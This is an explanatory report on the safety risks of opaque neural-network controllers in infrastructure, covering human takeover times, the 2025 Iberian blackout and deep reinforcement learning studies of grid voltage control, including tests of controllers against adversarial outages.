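# Safety risks of opaque neural networks in infrastructure control when no person can intervene in time

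## Deep networks as controllers and the time a person needs to intervene

A deep neural network uses many layers of learned numerical parameters to turn inputs, such as sensor readings, into outputs, such as commands. Engineers have built and tested such networks to control power grids, aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices, and some are in service. Electricity, transport and healthcare are critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Nobody can read from a network's parameters why it issues a given command, and in some of these systems a wrong command takes effect before anyone can correct it. *The Black Box Problem*, a preprint posted in November 2025, argues that these two facts together call for strict limits on where such networks may act alone.

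### From written rules to learned numbers

A controller is the part of a system that reads the system's state and issues commands to equipment. Cruise control, for example, reads a car's speed and adjusts the throttle. A controller works in a closed loop, in which each command changes the state and the controller reads the new state before issuing the next command. Later commands can therefore correct an error or make it worse.

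Traditional controllers follow either written rules or a physical model, and an engineer can check either kind by reading it. For a car closing on a slower one ahead, a written rule might be "brake if the gap is under 30 metres". A model-based controller would calculate the deceleration needed to eliminate the closing speed *v* within the gap *d*, which is *v*²/(2*d*). At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 25 metres, this is 2 metres per second squared.

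A network does the same job with weighted sums. Here is a toy version with one layer of two units and invented parameters, where *g* is the gap in tens of metres and *s* the closing speed in tens of metres per second:

unit A = max(0, −0.3*g* + 1.2*s* + 0.4)

unit B = max(0, 0.5*g* − 0.9*s* − 0.6)

braking = 2.4 × A − 1.1 × B

For the same situation (*g* = 2.5, *s* = 1), unit A gives 0.85, unit B gives 0, and the braking command is 2.04, almost exactly the physical answer. At a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the formula gives gentle braking of 0.25, but the network outputs −1.6, so the car speeds up towards the one in front.

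A person can find that fault in an eight-parameter network with a few minutes of arithmetic. Networks in practical use have millions or billions of parameters, and a training algorithm, not an engineer, sets their values. The algorithm adjusts them step by step to reduce a measure of error on example data or, in deep reinforcement learning, to increase a numerical reward that the network receives through trial and error, usually in simulation.

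### What opacity means

A network is opaque in this sense even to someone who has the file and can read every parameter and repeat every multiplication. The parameters do not provide a short reason for the output, such as "it braked because the gap was closing fast", that would also tell a person what the network will do next time. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the difficulty in similar terms. Networks plainly extract informative features from their inputs, but it is hard to establish how those features are defined and where they stop applying, so engineers cannot find gaps and errors by inspecting the parameters.

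Control engineering has relied heavily on that kind of inspection. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) contrast systems that engineers describe with explicit equations, which they have long been able to test for stability and robustness, with neural networks, which represent their behaviour only implicitly. The established tests do not apply directly to networks, although researchers have adapted some of them to particular kinds.

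Opacity causes problems before, during and after a failure. Before a failure, it makes it hard for engineers to predict where the controller will go wrong. They can test a conventional component against a written specification, but a learned one has only its training examples, which never cover every combination of inputs. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, does not yet scale to the largest networks, so engineers rely on testing instead. Test data can have the same gaps as the training data. The National Academies committee mentions a vision system for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Testing it on photographs of bears in the same snowy settings would not have revealed the flaw.

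The committee also compared the 97 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion that designers commonly require of safety-critical systems. The comparison is inexact because the classifier's accuracy is measured on individual photographs, while the required rate applies to a whole system, which may have radar or other sensors to catch what the camera misses. Still, testing alone can do little to show that a system meets that rate, because engineers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to support it with 95 percent confidence.

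During operation, a person or another system has to notice when the network has erred. This is hard because a network returns a command for any input, and a wrong command looks like a right one. Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. But according to the National Academies committee, a network learns only the features that its training task required, so a learned detector may classify an object that is new in some other respect as ordinary.

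After an error, recorded inputs and outputs can often show which component erred and when. Tracing the error to particular training data, or to conditions the system wasn't designed for, is still on the National Academies' list of research needs. Engineers who retrain the network without knowing the cause can't be sure whether they have removed the fault or moved it elsewhere. Post hoc explanations, which use a second method to explain an output after the network has produced it, are one attempt to identify the cause.

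### The time condition

Suppose a controller errs and a person is there to correct it. The person has to detect the fault, understand it, decide what to do and act:

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < available time

The time available to intervene runs from the first detectable sign of a fault to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. If a person needs longer than that to intervene, human oversight cannot prevent the harm.

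The best measurements of the time a person needs to intervene come from automated driving, because some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle and then signal the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies. They measured from the signal, or from the critical event itself, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button, and found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, subtract this response time from the warning time and call the remainder the takeover buffer, which is hazardous when negative.

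In experiments, a car commonly warns its driver 7 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. At 120 kilometres an hour, the obstacle is then 233 metres away. If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 79 metres to stop. The driver therefore has only the first 154 metres, or 4.6 seconds, in which to start braking.

| Driver | Response time (s) | Time to spare (s) | Response time from |
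|---|---|---|---|
| Average in urgent situations | 2.25 | 2.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Average over all conditions | 2.72 | 1.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Average when holding a device | 3.61 | 1.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Average older driver, reading | 4.33 | 0.3 | Liang and colleagues |
| Older driver, reading, one standard deviation slower | 6.17 | −1.6 | Liang and colleagues |

Average response times are a poor basis for design because the distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, who do not stop in time even though the average driver does. The older readers in the last two rows did face low urgency, and people respond faster when they must. In paired comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that longer warnings lengthened responses by 1.35 seconds on average. But hurried responses are often poor, and Liang and colleagues report that tight time limits lead to overreactions and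 worse control. Nearly all of these measurements also come from simulators. Reports from four manufacturers on 1,143 handovers gave averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

These drivers had an easy task in one respect, because they could look at the road and did not need to work out what the network was doing. In an example from *The Black Box Problem*, an operator who doubts a network's recommendation about a reactor has to check it against the sensor readings, which uses up available time. A fast controller that issues a command every 20 milliseconds issues 136 commands in the 2.72 seconds an average driver needs to respond to one event.

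### Why a person cannot step in

Voltage and frequency on a failing grid can change faster than any operator can react, even with better training or clearer alarms. When this happens, only another automatic device can respond in time.

Other systems would give a person enough time to intervene, but nobody is present. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car needs no human help within the conditions set for it, and it may carry no one who can drive, or no one at all.

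A person who is present may still be inattentive or asleep. In the few studies that Zhang and colleagues could compare, drivers who had their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert ones. Someone asleep in bed beside a medical device may not respond for hours. The National Academies committee notes that even when supervisors are awake, human monitoring breaks down as tasks grow more complex and as one person watches more robots.

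The remaining obstacle is that some actions cannot be undone. Once a pump has injected insulin, even an alert person cannot remove it. They can sometimes treat the consequences, but they can prevent the injection only by checking the command before the pump carries it out.

### Safe states

How much this matters depends on what happens when nobody responds. A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without harm, such as a reactor being shut down. If the system can easily reach a safe state, designers can make it the default whenever the detector raises an alarm or the person does not respond. A false alarm then wastes money or causes inconvenience, so designers can set the detector to trip easily. A car only partly fits this approach, because stopping is usually safe but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

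An aircraft in flight and a grid carrying load have no safe state they can enter quickly. The aircraft needs a controller until it lands, and cutting the grid's supply to customers such as hospitals and communications is the harm its controller exists to prevent. In such systems, switching off a suspect neural network helps only if something else can take over at once. That might be a simpler controller or a safety filter, which is a separate component that checks each command and replaces any that would break a safety rule.

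### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a network was trained on and those it meets in use. The National Academies committee gives three causes: training data that left out part of the intended operating range, simulations that differ from reality, and a change in how often rare cases occur. A rise in rare cases is harmful because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on them to improve accuracy on common ones. In one drone race, a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after a small change to the track. Ullrich and colleagues point out that some shift is unavoidable in physical equipment, since sensors are noisy, parts vary within their tolerances and technicians recalibrate them.

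An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a network give a wrong output. In 2018 researchers put stickers on stop signs, and a network read them as speed limit signs. Attacks can also add up small changes across many inputs. If a unit sums 10,000 pixels with weights of size 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight shifts the sum by 10, though a person sees no difference. On one standard image benchmark, the best defended networks had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy under attack when the National Academies committee reviewed them. These results are for images, and a grid controller that reads a few dozen measurements gives an attacker fewer small changes to add up, so its risk needs to be tested separately.

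### The case for strict limits

The preprint *The Black Box Problem* limits its recommendation on opaque networks in infrastructure to fully autonomous systems whose decisions nobody can adequately verify or explain before a catastrophic failure, in roles where people have no time to intervene. It suggests prohibiting some of these systems, such as those for primary nuclear safety control, until assurance methods mature.

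The argument depends on both speed and opacity. Speed removes the chance to correct a command, and opacity weakens the advance checking that would have to replace that correction. Speed alone is not enough, since anti-lock brakes act without waiting for the driver's approval and hardly anyone wants them to wait. Opacity alone would not be enough either if a person had time to catch the mistakes.

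The preprint is limited as evidence, though, because it is a literature review with no experiments of its own, and few of the incidents it collects involve a neural network controlling anything physical. The vehicle crashes come closest. Its grid example, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power system, was a cyberattack on conventional controls, as the preprint acknowledges. Other examples concern facial recognition, a chatbot and algorithmic trading.

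The National Academies had released their report five weeks earlier, in October 2025, with knowledge current to the end of 2024. The two documents largely agree on the technical weaknesses. The committee found that today's machine-learning components do not meet the standards for safety-critical use, because their training gives rare events too little weight and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in all operating conditions. But opacity is only one of the five difficulties it lists, alongside statistical error, patchy training data, undetected novelty and adversarial attack, and a network that people could read would still have several of the others. The committee also proposes a different main remedy, a new engineering discipline that builds dependable systems out of components it expects never to be perfect. If engineers can do that for a particular network in a particular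 role, the network would meet the preprint's own condition ("verified or explained"), even if nobody can say why it issues the commands it does.

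## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: a grid collapse faster than its operators

On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. About 55 million people lost power, and parts of Spain did not get it back for 16 hours. Nothing in the published findings suggests that a neural network played any part. Human operators and conventional automatic equipment ran the grid, and investigators timed the main events to the second or better. The case shows how little time operators can have when a grid is failing, and what conventional automation does in that time.

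A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids. Their final report, published in March 2026, describes many interacting causes, most of them related to voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout in continental Europe in which a series of generators disconnected while the voltage rose.

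### Voltage and reactive power

Spain's main transmission lines run at a nominal 400 kilovolts. Excess voltage can damage equipment, so power plants and transformers have overvoltage protection, a relay that disconnects ("trips") them when the voltage stays above a set threshold for a set time. Wind and solar plants on the 400-kilovolt grid typically trip after about one second at 444 kilovolts, according to *Summary of Available Information Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a set of slides from EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry.

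Operators keep the voltage within limits by managing reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, the coils in motors and transformers store energy in a magnetic field and return it twice in every cycle, or 100 times a second in Europe. Capacitors do the same with an electric field, storing energy while the coils return it. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow, which does no useful work. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage.

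A transmission line does both, as Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains. Its absorption grows with the square of the current it carries, while its production depends on the voltage, which changes much less:

reactive power absorbed by a line = *a* × current² − *b* × voltage²

Suppose a busy line absorbs 120 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and produces 60. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, or 30 megavars, but still produces 60, so it now produces 30 more than it absorbs. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up.

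Reactive power cannot travel far, because moving it along a line requires a voltage difference between the two ends, and the permitted range is narrow. Something close to the problem has to absorb it. Conventional power stations do this with a regulator that responds continuously to the voltage, but on 28 April only ten were doing so in Spain, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants stood. Those plants were capable of regulating voltage too. Spanish rules instead had them absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. At the top of the range that EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives, the rule works out as roughly:

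reactive power absorbed = 0.2 × power generated

This formula does not include voltage, so a plant following it did not absorb more reactive power when the voltage rose. It also absorbed less whenever it generated less.

### From normal operation to blackout in 84 seconds

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two bouts of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung up and down. The operators stopped them by reconnecting ten transmission lines, cutting exports to France and disconnecting some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. All three measures also raised the voltage, but at 12:32 it was still below 420 kilovolts and within limits.

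The table combines times and losses from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and Bialek.

| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltages rise; wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | about 710 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off the plants behind it | 355 |
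| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco trips | |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24.0 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, trips | |

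Each disconnection raised the voltage because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power, up to 71 megavars for the 355 megawatts lost at Granada. The lines that had carried its output were also less loaded, so they absorbed less reactive power too. The higher voltage then pushed other plants past their thresholds, and their disconnection raised it again. The loss near Badajoz came nineteen seconds after the one at Granada, but the next group of plants disconnected only about a second after that. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, on a smaller scale, and the grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

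Spain's power plants had little margin for high voltage. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grid below 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed 435, and its plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some were set to disconnect below the required voltage, or had relays that tripped with no delay.

This helps explain why about 2,000 megawatts had already tripped by 12:33:18, when the transmission voltage first passed 435 kilovolts. EPRI suggests another reason for the early trips. Many plants connect to the grid through a shared transformer with a tap changer, a mechanical switch that corrects the voltage on the plants' side. The grid voltage was rising in places by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds, probably too fast for the switches to follow, so the voltage on the plants' side went too high while the grid was still within its limits.

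### Reactors that people had to switch by hand

Nobody has established when it became too late for an operator to prevent the collapse, but 12:33:19, when the grid began to fall out of step, is a generous estimate. By that estimate, an operator had 79 seconds to act from the first rise in voltage, 22 seconds from the Granada trip, and 3 seconds from the losses near Badajoz. An alarm set at the legal limit of 435 kilovolts would have given about one second's warning.

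Seventy-nine seconds would be ample time for a driver to take over a car, but a grid operator has to recognise a trend across many substations and then choose equipment close enough to the problem to affect it.

At 12:32, according to ENTSO-E, only about 58 percent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. They had to decide to reconnect the reactors and switch them manually, and the grid collapsed before they could finish.

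That morning, operators took more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage, according to EPRI. These included disconnecting 17 reactors and reconnecting five lines in one ten-minute period. Control rooms usually have software that checks whether the grid could survive the next fault, but it typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so its latest result is out of date after a burst of switching. The public reports that EPRI reviewed do not document which tools the Spanish control room had.

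Automatic switching is an established alternative. Bialek reports that about half of France's reactors can connect themselves when the voltage rises quickly. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 such devices switched automatically and helped to prevent a collapse.

It is less certain that automatic reactors alone would have saved the Iberian grid. Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations showed, more broadly, that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that its reactors worked correctly and were never a substitute for the continuous control that power stations were required to provide. The panel did find that several large conventional generators had delivered the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time.

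The operators also arguably had hours rather than seconds to act. At about 10:30 that morning, high voltage had already caused at least one industrial customer to disconnect, and EPRI argues that operators elsewhere would typically have started fast hydroelectric units to strengthen voltage control. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the generating companies in dispute with Red Eléctrica, paid for EPRI's review, so its criticism of the control room calls for some caution. But *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, also describes conditions that were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". The panel itself faulted grid operators for weak real-time monitoring, according to *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say* (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026).

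The grid had been running with thin reserves that morning. Larger reserves would have slowed the rise in voltage and given people more than 79 seconds to act. Responsibility is still unsettled. The panel's mandate excluded liability, and Red Eléctrica insists that it "did not fail". In April 2026 Spain's markets regulator opened a case against the company over alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and five cases against each of the big generating companies. None had produced a result when Bialek's paper appeared in August.

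### Automatic defences built for a different fault

When the operators ran out of time, the automatic defence plans took over. The main one, load shedding, protects a grid that has too little generation. Generators across Europe run in sync at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and they slow down when demand exceeds supply. If the frequency drops far enough, relays disconnect customers in stages until supply and demand balance again. In Spain, the relays disconnect pumps and industrial users first, then start on households and other customers at 49 hertz. More than half the load should be off by 48 hertz.

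Load shedding in both countries worked as designed, and the panel confirmed that it met the requirements, but it could not stop the collapse. The frequency was falling because plants were tripping on high voltage, and disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, since their motors stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines became less loaded. This probably did little harm, because the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. But the scheme had no way to correct the high voltage that was tripping the plants. The panel wrote that the defences were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse".

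This scheme was transparent, so anyone could read its thresholds and work out that shedding load raises the voltage. Engineers also had a partial warning from July 2021, when Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the European grid. Automatic schemes then disconnected 6.4 gigawatts of load, and overvoltage tripped about 1 gigawatt of generation in Spain, according to EPRI's slides. Engineers can find a flaw in a readable rule in advance, but only if they consider the right scenario.

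The overvoltage relays failed differently. Each disconnected its own plant to protect it, and together they removed generation and reactive power absorption that the grid needed. Their readable settings helped afterwards, because investigators could compare a threshold with the rules, find it too low and recommend a correction. But several plant owners had no fault records, pv magazine reports, and the panel never established why most of the 928 megawatts of generation lost in the last group had tripped.

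Conventional automation also clearly succeeded that day. Protection devices cut the lines to France as soon as the two grids fell out of step, a situation the devices were designed for. This kept the collapse from spreading across the continent.

The blackout is good evidence that a grid can fail too fast for people to correct it, but it isn't direct evidence about the opacity of neural networks. It suggests that a learned voltage controller would need testing on kinds of collapse that have never happened, because grid records from before April 2025 contained no European blackout like this one.

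### More automation, but with fixed rules

The panel made 22 recommendations, all of them voluntary, and several call for automatic control. The most direct would replace the fixed ratio at wind and solar plants with a rule that responds to the voltage. In its simplest form, such a rule is:

reactive power absorbed = *k* × (measured voltage − target voltage)

For illustration, if *k* were 10 megavars per kilovolt and the target were 410 kilovolts, a plant would absorb 100 megavars at 420 kilovolts and 200 at 430, up to the limit of its equipment. The plant would then counteract a rise in voltage. Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025.

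Accounts differ on what the report recommends for shunt reactors. According to Power Magazine, it recommends that grid operators switch them automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a milder recommendation, that operators analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate.

The panel also recommends defence plans that detect and respond to rapid voltage changes, and load shedding that avoids disconnecting districts whose solar panels are supplying the grid. It further recommends correcting the settings of existing relays and requiring small solar installations to stay connected through brief overvoltages.

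All of these can work with thresholds and formulas that engineers write down and check. None of the recommendations that ENTSO-E, Power Magazine and Enlit describe calls for learned control, and ENTSO-E says the solutions are "already technologically deployable".

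## Deep reinforcement learning for grid voltage control

After the Iberian blackout, investigators recommended automatic voltage control by written formulas. Since at least 2019, researchers have been testing an alternative in which a deep network reads measurements from across a grid and chooses voltage settings for its generators. Researchers have also installed prototypes in Chinese control centres. But nearly all the published results come from simulations, and the prototypes appear to have given advice that people or conventional software could check before it was used.

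### How training works

In deep reinforcement learning, the neural network receives a state and returns an action. For voltage control, the state usually includes the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines, generators or customers connect) and the power flowing along every line. The action is a list of settings, such as a target voltage for each generator. Engineers express voltages "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value. On a 400-kilovolt grid, a normal range of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit is 380 to 420 kilovolts.

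A reward then scores the result of each action. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, give this rule in a study with ISO New England, which operates the grid in the north-eastern United States:

- a positive reward if every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05
- a negative reward if any bus is outside that range but all are between 0.8 and 1.2
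- a large penalty if any bus is outside 0.8 to 1.2, or if the simulator finds no solution

Suppose these are worth 100, −50 and −500, and a three-bus grid starts with one voltage too high:

| Moment | Bus A | Bus B | Bus C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.97 | |
| After the first action | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.97 | −50 |
| After the second action | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 100 |

The score for the whole attempt is the average reward, here 25. A network that corrected bus B in one action would score 100, so training favours quick corrections. In this basic form, the rule gives the same −50 for a voltage of 1.06 as for one of 1.19.

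Each attempt is an episode, and it takes place in a simulator. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 10,000 episodes on a standard 14-bus test grid, in these steps:

1. The simulator sets each customer's demand at random between 80 and 120 percent of normal, sometimes removes a line, and calculates the voltages.
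2. The network receives the state and returns an action.
3. The simulator applies the action, recalculates the voltages and issues a reward.
4. The cycle repeats until all voltages are normal, the calculation fails or the network runs out of attempts.

Meanwhile, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters. In the simplest version, the network estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each possible action, and the algorithm corrects that estimate after every step:

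new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best estimate for the next state − old estimate)

Here *α* sets the size of the correction and *γ* discounts later rewards. If the old estimate was 20, the reward is −50, the best estimate for the next state is 100, *α* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0.9, the new estimate is 20 + 0.1 × (−50 + 90 − 20), or 22. The action's immediate reward was poor, but its estimate rises slightly because it led to a state that the network can correct.

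The network has to try actions before it can estimate their value. In *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) started with entirely random actions and multiplied the probability of a random choice by 0.95 after each episode, which brings it below 1 percent after 90 episodes. By episode 5,000 in the 14-bus experiment, the network corrected six abnormal voltages with one action.

Scoring every possible action becomes impractical on larger grids. Five possible settings for each of five generators make 3,125 combinations. Later controllers therefore use one network to output the settings directly, and use other networks during training to estimate the value of those settings.

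### Grid Mind and the Jiangsu prototype

The 14-bus controller was the first version of Grid Mind, a project at GEIRI North America, a research institute in California. State Grid Corporation of China, which runs most of that country's grid, sponsored the work. In June 2019 Shi and Wang described Grid Mind as an assistant to grid operators in the medium term and the core of a "power system operation ROBOT" in the long term.

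That November the institute installed a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's subsidiary in Jiangsu province. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the prototype covered the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 high-voltage lines and five power plants. Every five minutes, it received a snapshot from the energy management system, the software that operators use to monitor and control the grid, and calculated a target voltage for each plant in less than 20 milliseconds. The targets were meant to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 per unit and to reduce the energy lost in the lines.

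Such networks each have about 24,000 to 49,000 parameters, based on the sizes the team lists. That is far fewer than a language model has, but still too many for anyone to find a fault by doing the arithmetic by hand.

Over six weeks, the team collected 7,249 snapshots, and the network produced valid settings for 99.41 percent of them. Among the 1,019 snapshots with abnormal voltages, it fully corrected 1,014 and improved the other five. Line losses fell by 3.6 percent on average.

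It is hard to tell how well the network would have handled new conditions. The team added two copies of the data, shuffled it, and used 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. If they shuffled all three copies together, as their description suggests, about 96 percent of the test snapshots also appeared in the training set. They also retrained the network on recent data twice a week during the six weeks.

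The task may also have been fairly easy. *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a study partly by the same team, used 10,433 snapshots from Jiangsu that all needed correction, with 1,000 kept for testing. The study compared trained networks with a program that tried random settings up to 1,000 times per snapshot.

| Method | Unsolved out of 1,000 | Average attempts |
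|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 13 | 12.0 |
| Trained network with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
| Trained network without randomness | 22 | 1 |
| Network that imitates successful random actions | 21 | 1 |

The trained networks were much faster, which matters because nobody can try a dozen random settings on a live grid. But their success rate of about 98 percent is less impressive given that random settings eventually solve 98.7 percent. The network without randomness also failed on at least nine snapshots that had a solution, and nobody can tell from its parameters which snapshots it will fail on.

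### Whether the prototype acted on its own

The published descriptions do not specify whether the Jiangsu prototype's settings went straight to the power plants, but most of the evidence suggests that they did not. In the original design by Diao and colleagues, human operators verify each action before it takes effect, and a diagram in the Shi and Wang slides shows "supervisor verification" at the same point. In their 2020 paper, Diao and colleagues describe the results as numerical simulations on real snapshots. They also mention a separate pilot, then under way, that would apply the network's commands "in a closed-loop form" by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. They would have had little reason to single out that pilot if the prototype already worked in a closed loop.

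A five-minute cycle may leave operators time to intervene. The network takes only 20 milliseconds to propose settings, so an operator could spend a minute or two checking them before the next snapshot. Operators can do this without understanding the network's parameters, by entering the proposed settings into a conventional power-flow program, which calculates the resulting voltages from the physics of the grid.

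The same cycle makes the prototype unsuitable for an emergency like the Iberian one. Operators there had 79 seconds, and a system that takes a snapshot every 300 seconds would have had about a one-in-four chance of taking one in that time.

Research continued after 2020, but its use in operation is less clear. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a prototype in a provincial control centre in East China that also worked from five-minute snapshots. The study tested the network's actions on top of conventional automatic voltage control, and its procedure calls for a power-flow program to check each action before anyone carries it out. On about 3,000 test snapshots, the network corrected every abnormal voltage in at most two steps. The paper reports no results from the earlier closed-loop pilot.

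### The ISO New England study

Di Shi, who had worked on Grid Mind, later led the study with ISO New England. Five of its seven authors worked for the grid operator, which also paid for part of the research. They set out to answer questions that operators had raised, including whether a network would still work if its training simulator was slightly wrong or if a line went out of service. They used three grid models:

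| Model | Size | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 14-bus, a standard test grid | 14 buses, 5 generators | Errors in the model |
| Illinois 200-bus, an artificial grid | 200 buses, 49 generators | Errors in the model; outages of the ten most heavily loaded lines |
| ISO New England's own model | about 1,200 buses after simplification from 21,000 | 20 selected outages; 10 new outages |

Shi and colleagues trained the networks on a simulator with deliberate errors, then tested them on the correct model. The errors were in impedance, which determines how the voltage changes along a line that is carrying current. In one version, the impedance of a single line was wrong by 8 percent, in another by 20 percent, and in a third every line had a random error of up to 20 percent either way. Each test used 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes, repeated with different random starting points.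 On the 200-bus grid, the networks corrected voltages almost as well as those trained on the exact model, usually in one step, although the errors could increase line losses. The researchers did not report this test for the New England model.

The researchers then disconnected lines in the New England model. Grid operators plan for "N-1" conditions, in which any one component has failed, and for some "N-2" conditions, in which two have. The researchers trained a network on 20 selected outages of these kinds, and it kept voltages within limits. Some of the outages required no action because disconnecting the line had itself brought the voltages back to normal.

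The final outage test used the same network in 5,000 scenarios with varying conditions, covering ten outages that were not in its training. The network corrected the voltages in one step in every scenario.

This is the best published result on how such controllers handle unfamiliar conditions, but it covers only ten new outages. The 5,000 scenarios are variations on those ten, so they don't represent 5,000 different failures. If the researchers had drawn the ten at random, ten successes would rule out only failure rates above 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They chose the ten for variety and difficulty, so the result is somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests. Still, a grid with 3,400 branches has nearly 5.8 million possible pairs of outages.

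Another experiment shows how much a network's behavior depends on its reward. On the 200-bus grid, the researchers had a network control 17 transformers with adjustable voltage ratios. When the reward counted only voltages, one network adjusted an average of 16.2 of the 17 in each scenario. After the researchers added a bonus for every transformer the network did not adjust, the average fell to 10.6. The first network had been causing needless wear on equipment because its reward did not discourage unnecessary adjustments.

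### What steady-state simulations leave out

All these simulators calculate a steady state, meaning the voltages and power flows after the grid has settled. Diao and colleagues (2019) state that they leave out the transient behaviour between steady states. A correction "in one step" therefore means one round of calculation, which does not indicate how many seconds the correction would take on real equipment or what else would happen in that time.

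Events in between were decisive in the Iberian collapse. The typical threshold for disconnecting wind and solar plants is 444 kilovolts, or 1.11 per unit. Under the reward rule above, a bus at 1.11 receives an ordinary negative reward, and the network can try again on an otherwise unchanged grid. On a real grid, plants would already be disconnecting and pushing the voltage higher, so the grid's state would have changed before the network's first command took effect.

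A neural network trained only on steady grid states has no training data from cascading failures. Even a high success rate on steady states is evidence only of how well it makes routine corrections over minutes, not of how it would perform in an emergency lasting seconds.

Researchers can train controllers on faster events by switching to time-domain simulations, which calculate how a grid changes from moment to moment after a large disturbance. In work for PSERC, a US research consortium, engineers used these simulations to train a generator controller intended to prevent cascading voltage failures. Such simulations need far more computing because every second of grid behaviour takes many small calculations.

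### Tests with hostile outages

The studies above used outages that researchers had selected or drawn at random. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when an attacker picks the outages. The controllers it tested had won or placed highly in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions on simulated grids. They prevent overloads by switching lines and adjusting generators, whereas the controllers discussed above regulate voltage.

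The researchers trained a second network to do as much damage as possible by disconnecting lines. They let it attack only at set intervals, limited it to about a sixth of the lines, and excluded lines whose loss would immediately cause a blackout. These attacks change the grid itself, whereas an adversarial input changes only what a network receives.

The table shows the results for one winning controller on a grid with 36 substations. A controller that does nothing on an undisturbed grid would score 0, and the best possible score is 100. Each step represents five minutes, and a full test lasts 864 steps, or three days.

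| Condition | Score | Average steps before a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 41.2 | 738 |
| Random disconnections | −67.6 | 55 |
| Disconnections chosen by the trained attacker | −80.8 | 35 |

The attacker reduced the average survival time from about 61 hours to about 3. Random disconnections did nearly as much harm, so ordinary equipment failures could also be a problem. Another competition winner, which had completed all 864 steps without an attacker, lasted 7 steps under attack.

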